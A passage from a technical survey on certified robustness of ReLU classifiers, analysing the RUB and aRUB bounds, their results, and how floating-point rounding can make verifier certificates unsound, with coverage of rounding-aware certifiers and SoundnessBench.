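Setting both s and t to the clean activation pattern gives aRUB. Fixing t keeps the upper bound valid, since the minimum over t is never larger than the value at any particular t. But fixing s can invalidate it, because the formula takes a maximum over s, and the largest value may occur at a different pattern. In the example, the clean pattern s = (0, 0) gives 0, but s = (1, 1) gives −1 + ‖(2, 0)‖∞ = 1, the true maximum.

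### The two-layer theorem

RUB fixes t but keeps the full maximum over s. For the ℓ1 ball the dual norm is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest of 2M linear functions when the input has M coordinates. Each of these functions corresponds to a corner ±ρeₘ of the ball, where a single coordinate changes by the full radius. At a given corner, the best s is 1 for neurons with positive input and 0 for the others, which turns sa back into ReLU(a). For any t between 0 and 1, the theorem therefore gives

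worst lead ≤ max over the 2M corners of [(r⁺)ᵀReLU(a) − Σⱼ rⱼ⁻tⱼaⱼ] + c.

There is also a direct proof without conjugates. Since ReLU(a) ≥ ta, replacing −ReLU(a) by −ta can only raise the lead. The new expression is convex in δ, so its maximum over the ball lies at a corner.

In the example, both output weights are positive, so nothing needs replacing and the bound is the largest value of g at four corners. g is 1 at (0.5, 0), 0 at (−1.5, 0), and 0.5 at both (−0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1), so RUB gives exactly 1.

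The line ta is the same kind of lower line that CROWN uses for an unstable neuron, although Bertsimas and colleagues present their approach as an alternative to convex relaxation. The two methods differ on neurons with positive coefficients, where CROWN uses the upper edge of the triangle and RUB evaluates the ReLU itself. With one hidden layer and the same lower lines, RUB is therefore never looser than CROWN's backward pass on an ℓ1 ball. For ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) on the ℓ1 ball of radius 1 around the origin, RUB gives the true maximum of 1, while the triangle relaxation gives 1.5.

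### Deeper networks

For deeper networks, RUB carries two vectors through the layers at each corner. U is an upper bound on the neurons' inputs and N an upper bound on their negatives. They start as U = a and N = −a in the first layer, and each later layer with weights W and biases b computes

- new U = W⁺ReLU(U) + W⁻(t ⊙ N) + b
- new N = W⁻ReLU(U) + W⁺(t ⊙ N) − b

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative parts of the weights. Both vectors remain valid bounds from layer to layer, because ReLU(a) ≤ ReLU(U) and −ReLU(a) ≤ −ta ≤ tN. They also remain convex in δ, since the weights in these sums are non-negative. The largest value over the ball is therefore still at a corner, however many layers there are.

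The published derivation again uses conjugates and treats swapping the minimum and maximum as an equality at every layer. With more than one hidden layer, the swap generally gives only an upper bound, because the inputs to a later layer need not form a convex set. In the network that Mao and colleagues used to show the limits of joint constraints, the swap would give 0 as the smallest output instead of 1. The mistake does not affect soundness, which requires only the upper bound.

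### Where RUB is loose

In the exact formula, t can depend on s. RUB has to use one t for every s, and by the min-max inequality a minimum of maxima is at least the maximum of minima. The lead

ReLU(x + 1) − 2ReLU(x)

shows the effect for x between −2 and 1. It rises from 0 at x = −1 to its maximum of 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. With s = 1 the formula contains x + 1 − 2tx, and t = ½ makes this equal to 1 everywhere. With s = 0 it contains −2tx, and the best choice is t = 0. No single t suits both cases. The best compromise, t = ⅓, gives a bound of 4/3.

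Bertsimas and colleagues set t to the clean activation pattern instead of searching for the best value. This makes the bound exact at the clean input and therefore tight for small balls. If the clean input in this example is −0.5, the second neuron is off, so t is 0 and the bound rises to 2. RUB can even be looser than interval arithmetic. For the lead −ReLU(x) with clean input 0.5 and radius 3, the pattern gives t = 1 and a bound of 2.5, although the lead is never positive and interval arithmetic gives a bound of 0. Since every t between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, gradient descent on t could tighten it, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes.

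### Why only the ℓ1 ball, and what the corners cost

The convex upper bound on the lead is valid for any uncertainty set. The last step, finding the maximum of this bound, limits RUB to the ℓ1 ball. An ℓ∞ ball has 2ᴹ corners, and the maximum over an ℓ2 ball could lie anywhere on its surface. The 2021 paper calls the choice of the ℓ1 norm crucial. Villalobos Carballo's MIT doctoral thesis, *Integrating Optimization and Modern Machine Learning* (2024), includes a later version of the work. It calls the choice important and leaves other norms to future research.

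An ℓ1 guarantee gives little protection against small changes to every pixel. For an image with M pixels, an ℓ1 ball must have radius at least Mε to contain the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. With 784 pixels, an ℓ1 radius of 2.8 covers an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.0036, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps if pixels run from 0 to 1. The same ℓ1 ball allows an adversary to turn two pixels from black to white and change a third by 80 per cent of the full range.

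Each corner needs its own forward pass with two vectors per layer. An MNIST image has 1,568 corners and a CIFAR-10 image has 6,144. With three hidden layers of 200 neurons, RUB must keep more than six million hidden values for each CIFAR-10 image during training, compared with 600 for ordinary training. Bertsimas and colleagues did not have enough memory to process all the corners in parallel. They extended the theory to convolutional networks with max pooling but did not run RUB on them for the same reason.

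### Results on tabular data

For the main experiments, Bertsimas and colleagues trained more than 40,000 networks, each with three hidden layers of 200 neurons. The ℓ∞ training radii ranged from 0.00001 to 10, and the ℓ1 radii were larger by a factor of √M. For each attack and radius, they chose the settings that did best on validation data.

On the 46 UCI datasets, they ranked the methods by accuracy under FGSM-type and PGD attacks in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Below a radius of 0.1, aRUB trained on ℓ∞ balls tied with PGD training for the best average rank. PGD training then ranked best over a narrow range of radii, and RUB ranked best at larger radii. Under ℓ2 attacks of size 10, RUB did worse than PGD training on only three datasets and improved on it by more than 15 per cent on eight.

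Such a large radius is hard to interpret because the features were scaled to a standard deviation of 1. A typical record with M features lies about √M from the average record, so if there are fewer than 100 features, an adversary can turn most records into the average one. No network can then do much better than always predicting the most common class.

RUB was also fast on these datasets, which have few features. It processed 65 batches per second, compared with 18 or 19 for aRUB, 4.5 for PGD training and 713 for conventional training.

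### Results on images

The next table shows accuracy on MNIST under ℓ∞ attacks. Each figure is the lower of the PGD and FGSM accuracies. Figures in the same row can come from different networks because the settings were chosen separately for each radius. The last column gives training speed in batches per second, averaged over MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Clean | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | Speed |
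|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUB (ℓ1) | 98.44% | 86.09% | 68.52% | 4.8 |
| aRUB (ℓ1) | 98.52% | 86.84% | 61.88% | 53.1 |
| aRUB (ℓ∞) | 98.71% | 96.95% | 89.96% | 56.4 |
| Linearised loss | 98.24% | 84.69% | 65.08% | 343.5 |
| PGD examples | 98.20% | 96.99% | 93.16% | 3.7 |
| FGSM examples | 98.59% | 97.50% | 91.17% | 86 |
| Wong and Kolter | 98.12% | 90.78% | 37.81% | 12.2 |
| Conventional | 97.62% | 81.91% | 23.28% | 473 |

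At radius 0.1, aRUB matches PGD training and runs about 15 times as fast. Training on FGSM examples is even faster and slightly more accurate under attack, so aRUB has no clear advantage here. RUB does worse than these three methods, as expected of a method trained on ℓ1 balls. On images, RUB takes about as long as PGD training and roughly 100 times as long as conventional training.

Failed attacks account for some of the evidence behind the claim in the paper's abstract that RUB is substantially more robust than existing methods to large perturbations. On Fashion-MNIST, RUB had an accuracy of 37.77 per cent at an ℓ∞ radius of 5, compared with 18.52 per cent for PGD training. Pixels span a range of 1, or about 3 after standardisation, so at this radius an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image a single label, which is wrong for nine of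 the ten equally common classes. True robust accuracy is therefore at most about 10 per cent, and the attacks failed to find harmful perturbations that exist for more than a quarter of the images.

The certified accuracies do not depend on attacks. Bertsimas and colleagues applied the RUB bound to networks trained by several methods and counted the test images for which the bound showed that no incorrect class could score higher than the correct one. The table shows the results for ℓ1 balls.

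| Data and ℓ1 radius | RUB | aRUB (ℓ1) | PGD examples (ℓ∞) | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2.8 | 97.11% | 96.48% | 95.55% | 93.87% |
| MNIST, 28 | 74.96% | 26.05% | 11.60% | 10.23% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2.8 | 86.02% | 85.59% | 78.75% | 77.50% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 28 | 66.95% | 47.54% | 15.55% | 9.88% |
| CIFAR-10, 5.54 | 45.66% | 43.36% | 37.42% | 37.19% |
| CIFAR-10, 27.71 | 32.85% | 27.19% | 14.02% | 9.02% |

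At the smaller radii, the bound certifies most of the images that a network classifies correctly, even if the network was trained conventionally. At the larger radii, it certifies many images only for networks trained on ℓ1 balls, and those trained with RUB do clearly best. The comparison favours RUB because its networks were trained on the same bound that certifies them, while the PGD networks were trained against a different norm. A comparison with Wong and Kolter's method, trained and certified on ℓ1 balls, would be more informative, since their bound also works for that norm.

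Attacks on RUB networks roughly indicate how much robustness the bound fails to certify. Under ℓ1 attacks of size 28, accuracy was 91.84 per cent on MNIST and 75.70 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, which is 17 and 9 percentage points above the certified accuracy. Some of that difference may come from the separate choice of settings, and some from attacks that failed to find existing adversarial examples.

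Robust training also raised clean accuracy in these experiments. With dense networks on CIFAR-10, conventional training reached about 46 per cent and the other methods between 50 and 54. The dense networks probably overfitted, and the robust methods also had an extra setting to tune, the training radius. With convolutional networks the advantage almost disappeared. Conventional training reached 71.29 per cent, aRUB 71.17 or 72.03 depending on the norm, and PGD training 70.78.

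### Later uses

Later work has taken up aRUB rather than the provable bound. Bertsimas, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2021), in *Holistic Deep Learning*, combine it with a penalty on the number of non-zero weights and with protection against an unlucky choice of training data. For that protection, they minimise the largest average loss over any a of the N training examples. This inner maximum is linear in the variables that select the examples, so duality replaces it exactly with

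min over θ of θ + (1/a) Σₙ max(0, lossₙ − θ).

This exact robust counterpart uses the linearised losses, so the combined objective is still not a guaranteed bound on the worst case over input perturbations. The paper acknowledges this and recommends adversarial training or a provable bound for large uncertainty sets. In experiments on 45 UCI datasets and three image datasets, adding the other two terms further improved accuracy under attack.

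In the Aalto University master's thesis *A Robust Optimization Approach against Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images*, Lundqvist (2023) tested aRUB on a pre-trained 18-layer residual network, using eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, photographs of moles and chest X-rays. Lundqvist found aRUB competitive with adversarial training under FGSM and PGD attacks. Each task had two classes, so the lemma had no slack to offset linearisation errors.

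*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, by You and Lee, derives a different upper bound on the adversarial training loss. The paper uses this bound with fast adversarial training, which saves time but often explores too few perturbations, and reports significant gains in robustness.

*Holistic Deep Learning* appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2023. The paper that introduced aRUB and RUB was then under review at *Operations Research*, according to Villalobos Carballo's CV.

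## Certificates that fail under rounding, and bounds that allow for it

The soundness proofs for RUB and the convex relaxations assume exact arithmetic. Computers use floating-point numbers with a fixed number of binary digits and round the result of almost every operation. Rounding affects both the network's scores and the verifier's bounds, so a method proven sound in exact arithmetic can issue a certificate when a harmful perturbation exists.

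### One sum, two results

Double precision, the 64-bit format, keeps 53 significant binary digits. Between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴ it can represent only even numbers, so 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the usual rule rounds it down to 2⁵³. Hence

(2⁵³ + 1) + 1 = 2⁵³, but 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) = 2⁵³ + 2.

A neuron adds many terms, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images in a batch. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next. A verifier can therefore aim to bound either the exact output or every output the deployed program might produce. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call these goals theoretical soundness and practical soundness, and prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

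Careful verifiers use interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The interval contains the exact result, but it can miss a program's output if the program adds in a different order. In the sum above, a verifier that computes 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) does no rounding and gets an interval containing only the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2. A program that computes (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 outputs 2⁵³, which is outside this interval. If the verifier also adds in that order, it gets the interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4, which contains both results.

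Interval bounds are practically sound if they use the program's precision and follow its order of operations. If the program may use any order, the interval will miss a possible output for some inputs and verification orders. Sorting the terms by size does not reliably give the smallest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives it is NP-hard. Linear bounds such as CROWN's have the same weakness because they reduce to interval arithmetic when the inputs are constants.

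Szász and colleagues tested this by running eight verifiers in ten configurations on MNIST networks designed to behave differently in different environments. One network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another showed the same difference on a graphics card when the batch size changed from ten images to one. No configuration detected behaviour that appeared only in a precision other than its own. All ten detected the easiest of three order-dependent networks, four detected the second and none detected the hardest. The last failure matters less in practice, because that network's hidden behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments they tried.

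### Rounding as a second uncertainty set

A verifier doesn't need to know the order of the additions if its error bound holds for every order. In the standard model, each operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + e, where |e| is at most u. The value of u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision, 2⁻²⁴ in float32 and 2⁻¹¹ in float16. The model also adds a tiny constant for results close to zero, which we can ignore here, and requires a separate check that no number becomes too large for the format.

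Consider a dot product wᵀx with n terms. Each term wᵢxᵢ goes through one rounding in the multiplication and at most n − 1 in the additions, whatever their order. The computed value is therefore

Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ(1 + θᵢ), with |θᵢ| ≤ γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1,

and its error is at most γₙ Σᵢ |wᵢ||xᵢ|. When nu is small, γₙ is close to nu. For an image of 784 pixels with Σᵢ |wᵢ||xᵢ| = 10, the bound is about 10⁻¹² in double precision, 0.0005 in float32 and 4.7 in float16. The error depends on the sum of the absolute values, so it can be large compared with the result when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. The bound can also be almost exact. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 involves two additions and no multiplications, so its error is at most γ₂(2⁵³ + 2), which is just over 2, and the first order gives an error of exactly 2.

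In the language of robust optimisation, the factors θᵢ form a second uncertainty set. The computed dot product is the exact dot product for slightly different weights, each of which lies within γₙ|wᵢ| of its stored value. A certificate must then hold for every combination of an input perturbation δ and a rounding error θ. For a linear classifier with margin wᵀx + b and ℓ∞ perturbations, the dual-norm argument handles both, and the computed margin stays positive if

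wᵀx + b − ε‖w‖₁ − γₙ₊₁(Σᵢ |wᵢ|(|xᵢ| + ε) + |b|) > 0.

The last term is the extra margin that rounding requires. It usually overstates the actual error, because rounding errors rarely all reach their maximum size with the worst sign. If the network computes two class scores separately and then compares them, this term must use |w_y| + |w_j| instead of |w_y − w_j|, since the errors in the two scores may not cancel.

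### A certifier with a rounding allowance

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, extends this idea to deep networks. In exact arithmetic, a Lipschitz bound L on the margin certifies an input when its margin exceeds Lε. The floating-point network has no such bound, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the L of the exact network and separately bounds the effect of rounding. If m is the margin that the program computes at the clean input, the condition is

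m − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the clean input and E₂ bounds it over the whole ball. The proof needs both because it goes from the computed margin at x to the exact one, uses L to reach the exact margin at x + δ, and then returns to the computed margin there.

To find these errors, the certifier carries two numbers through the layers. One, r, bounds the length of the exact activation vector, and the other, D, bounds its distance from the computed vector. For a layer with n inputs, weights W and no bias,

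new D ≈ ‖W‖D + (n + 1)u‖|W|‖r,

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector and |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The first term carries the old error forward and the second adds the layer's own rounding. The ReLU adds nothing, since it never rounds and its slope is at most 1.

The certifier must also avoid underestimating the norms ‖W‖. An earlier certifier computed them with exact fractions, which took tens of hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Murray computes them in double precision and adds a bound on the rounding error, which takes about 20 seconds. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the certifier is a separate Python program without such a proof.

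The table shows the share of test inputs certified against ℓ2 perturbations on six fully connected networks. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and HIGGS is a particle physics dataset. For the column "Float32, measured", an additional run in double precision measures the activations and the rounding error at the clean input, and these measurements replace some of the worst-case bounds. The times are for this measured version, run on a laptop.

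| Network | Radius | Exact arithmetic | Float32 | Float32, measured | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% | 5 ms |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% | 9 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% | 14 ms |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% | 14 ms |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% | 8 ms |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% | 16 ms |

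Without the measurements, the certifier takes 2 to 8 milliseconds per input. Computing the norms takes another 5 seconds to 3 minutes, once per network.

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, which is 207 times the radius on CIFAR-10 and 35 times on EMNIST. Network size does not explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one point. Without measurements, the average rounding allowance is 1.09 times the average of Lε on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times on EMNIST. For an input that only just passes the test, allowing for rounding therefore roughly halves the certified radius on CIFAR-10 and reduces it by about 7 per cent on EMNIST. No network loses certificates in double precision, but in float16 the certifier cannot certify any input.

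Linear relaxations can lose much more certified accuracy when they allow for rounding. Murray compared the certifier with DeepPoly, which computes linear bounds much as CROWN does and has a version that allows for rounding. In float32, DeepPoly kept 99.6 per cent of its certified accuracy on MNIST, but only 35.4 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 7.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, even though Murray left out part of its rounding allowance. DeepPoly adds an allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances add up as the network gets deeper and wider. In double precision, DeepPoly also lost no certified accuracy.

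### Rounding at the usual radii

Murray also looked for failures of the earlier certifier, whose own calculations are exact and formally verified. On the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the search found false certificates at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in float32, and between 0.0004 and 0.009 in float16. The falsely certified inputs were points that the search had moved close to the decision boundary.

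At the usual radii, a PGD search over images with 8-bit pixel values found no false certificates on the test images. PGD can miss perturbations, but the new certifier confirms most of the certificates issued in exact arithmetic. It leaves nine of 9,574 unconfirmed on MNIST and 1,317 of 4,612 on CIFAR-10, though its allowance for rounding on CIFAR-10 may just be larger than necessary. Rounding in float32 is therefore a small risk for networks like these at the usual radii.

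Lipschitz certificates usually leave some margin, which helps absorb rounding errors. A complete verifier can certify a radius that reaches almost exactly to the decision boundary, where even a tiny error can make the certificate false. Murray cites Jia and Rinard, who found false certificates from complete verifiers by searching for inputs where this happens.

The risk is much greater when an adversary supplies the network. Murray's modifications to the three networks greatly increased their rounding errors but lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points. The exact-arithmetic certifier still certified 9,549 MNIST test images at the usual radius, and the search refuted 24 of these certificates. It refuted 2.5 per cent of the certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 7.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. The new certifier rejected every input on the modified networks.

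Rounding also makes it harder to judge a counterexample. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the uncertainty set, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The input must lie exactly inside the set, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property, any tool that reported a proof is penalised. If the output only comes within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the tool that found the input still gets full points, but other tools receive no penalty. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer in borderline cases depends on the implementation.

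### Verifying the program itself

Software verifiers offer a more direct solution because they analyse the program's code under the rules of floating-point arithmetic. They can find errors that do not exist in the mathematical model. For example, the activation function x/(1 + |x|) always increases with x in exact arithmetic, but in float32 it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

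In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight such verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes per program, the verifiers on average gave the correct answer in 11 per cent of cases, a wrong one in 3 per cent, and none in the rest. Nearly all the wrong answers were false alarms. Only PeSCo reported false proofs, ten in total. The average success rate was 42 per cent on single layers but below 10 per cent on every group of complete networks.

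The 2024 version of the software verifier ESBMC gave 162 correct answers, the most of any tool that made no errors. The 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and none wrong. Software verifiers cannot yet replace the relaxation-based tools, which handle far larger networks but generally assume exact arithmetic.

Manino and colleagues also translated networks from the verification competition into C. For two of the 208 properties with known counterexamples, none of those counterexamples still worked in the C program. This suggests that implementation details seldom change the answer for such networks, though it doesn't show whether the translation created new counterexamples.

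### Planted counterexamples

A verifier can also issue false certificates because of a programming error. In the 2023 competition, the Marabou verifier reported proofs for every problem in a vision transformer benchmark. The organisers later traced these unsound results to Marabou's use of an external solver.

SoundnessBench, the competition benchmark with planted counterexamples, can expose such errors. Kaulen and colleagues note that every problem in its 2025 version has a counterexample, so any reported proof probably indicates a bug. The full collection, which Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe in *SoundnessBench*, has 206 planted counterexamples in 26 small networks. They kept only counterexamples that strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, failed to find. They also added ordinary problems without planted counterexamples, so that developers could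 not assume every property was false.

The tests revealed errors in three established verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which share a library for computing bounds, both reported false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each group of values with its mean. α,β-CROWN reported seven or ten false proofs, depending on how it split the problem. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29, on vision transformers and a network with tanh activations. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported none on the networks they supported.

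No tool reported a false proof for the standard convolutional or fully connected ReLU networks, which are the most common cases, but a finite set of tests cannot rule out errors elsewhere. If a verifier accompanies each answer with a proof that a separate program can check, users don't have to trust the verifier's own code for that answer. So far, only some verifiers can do this.
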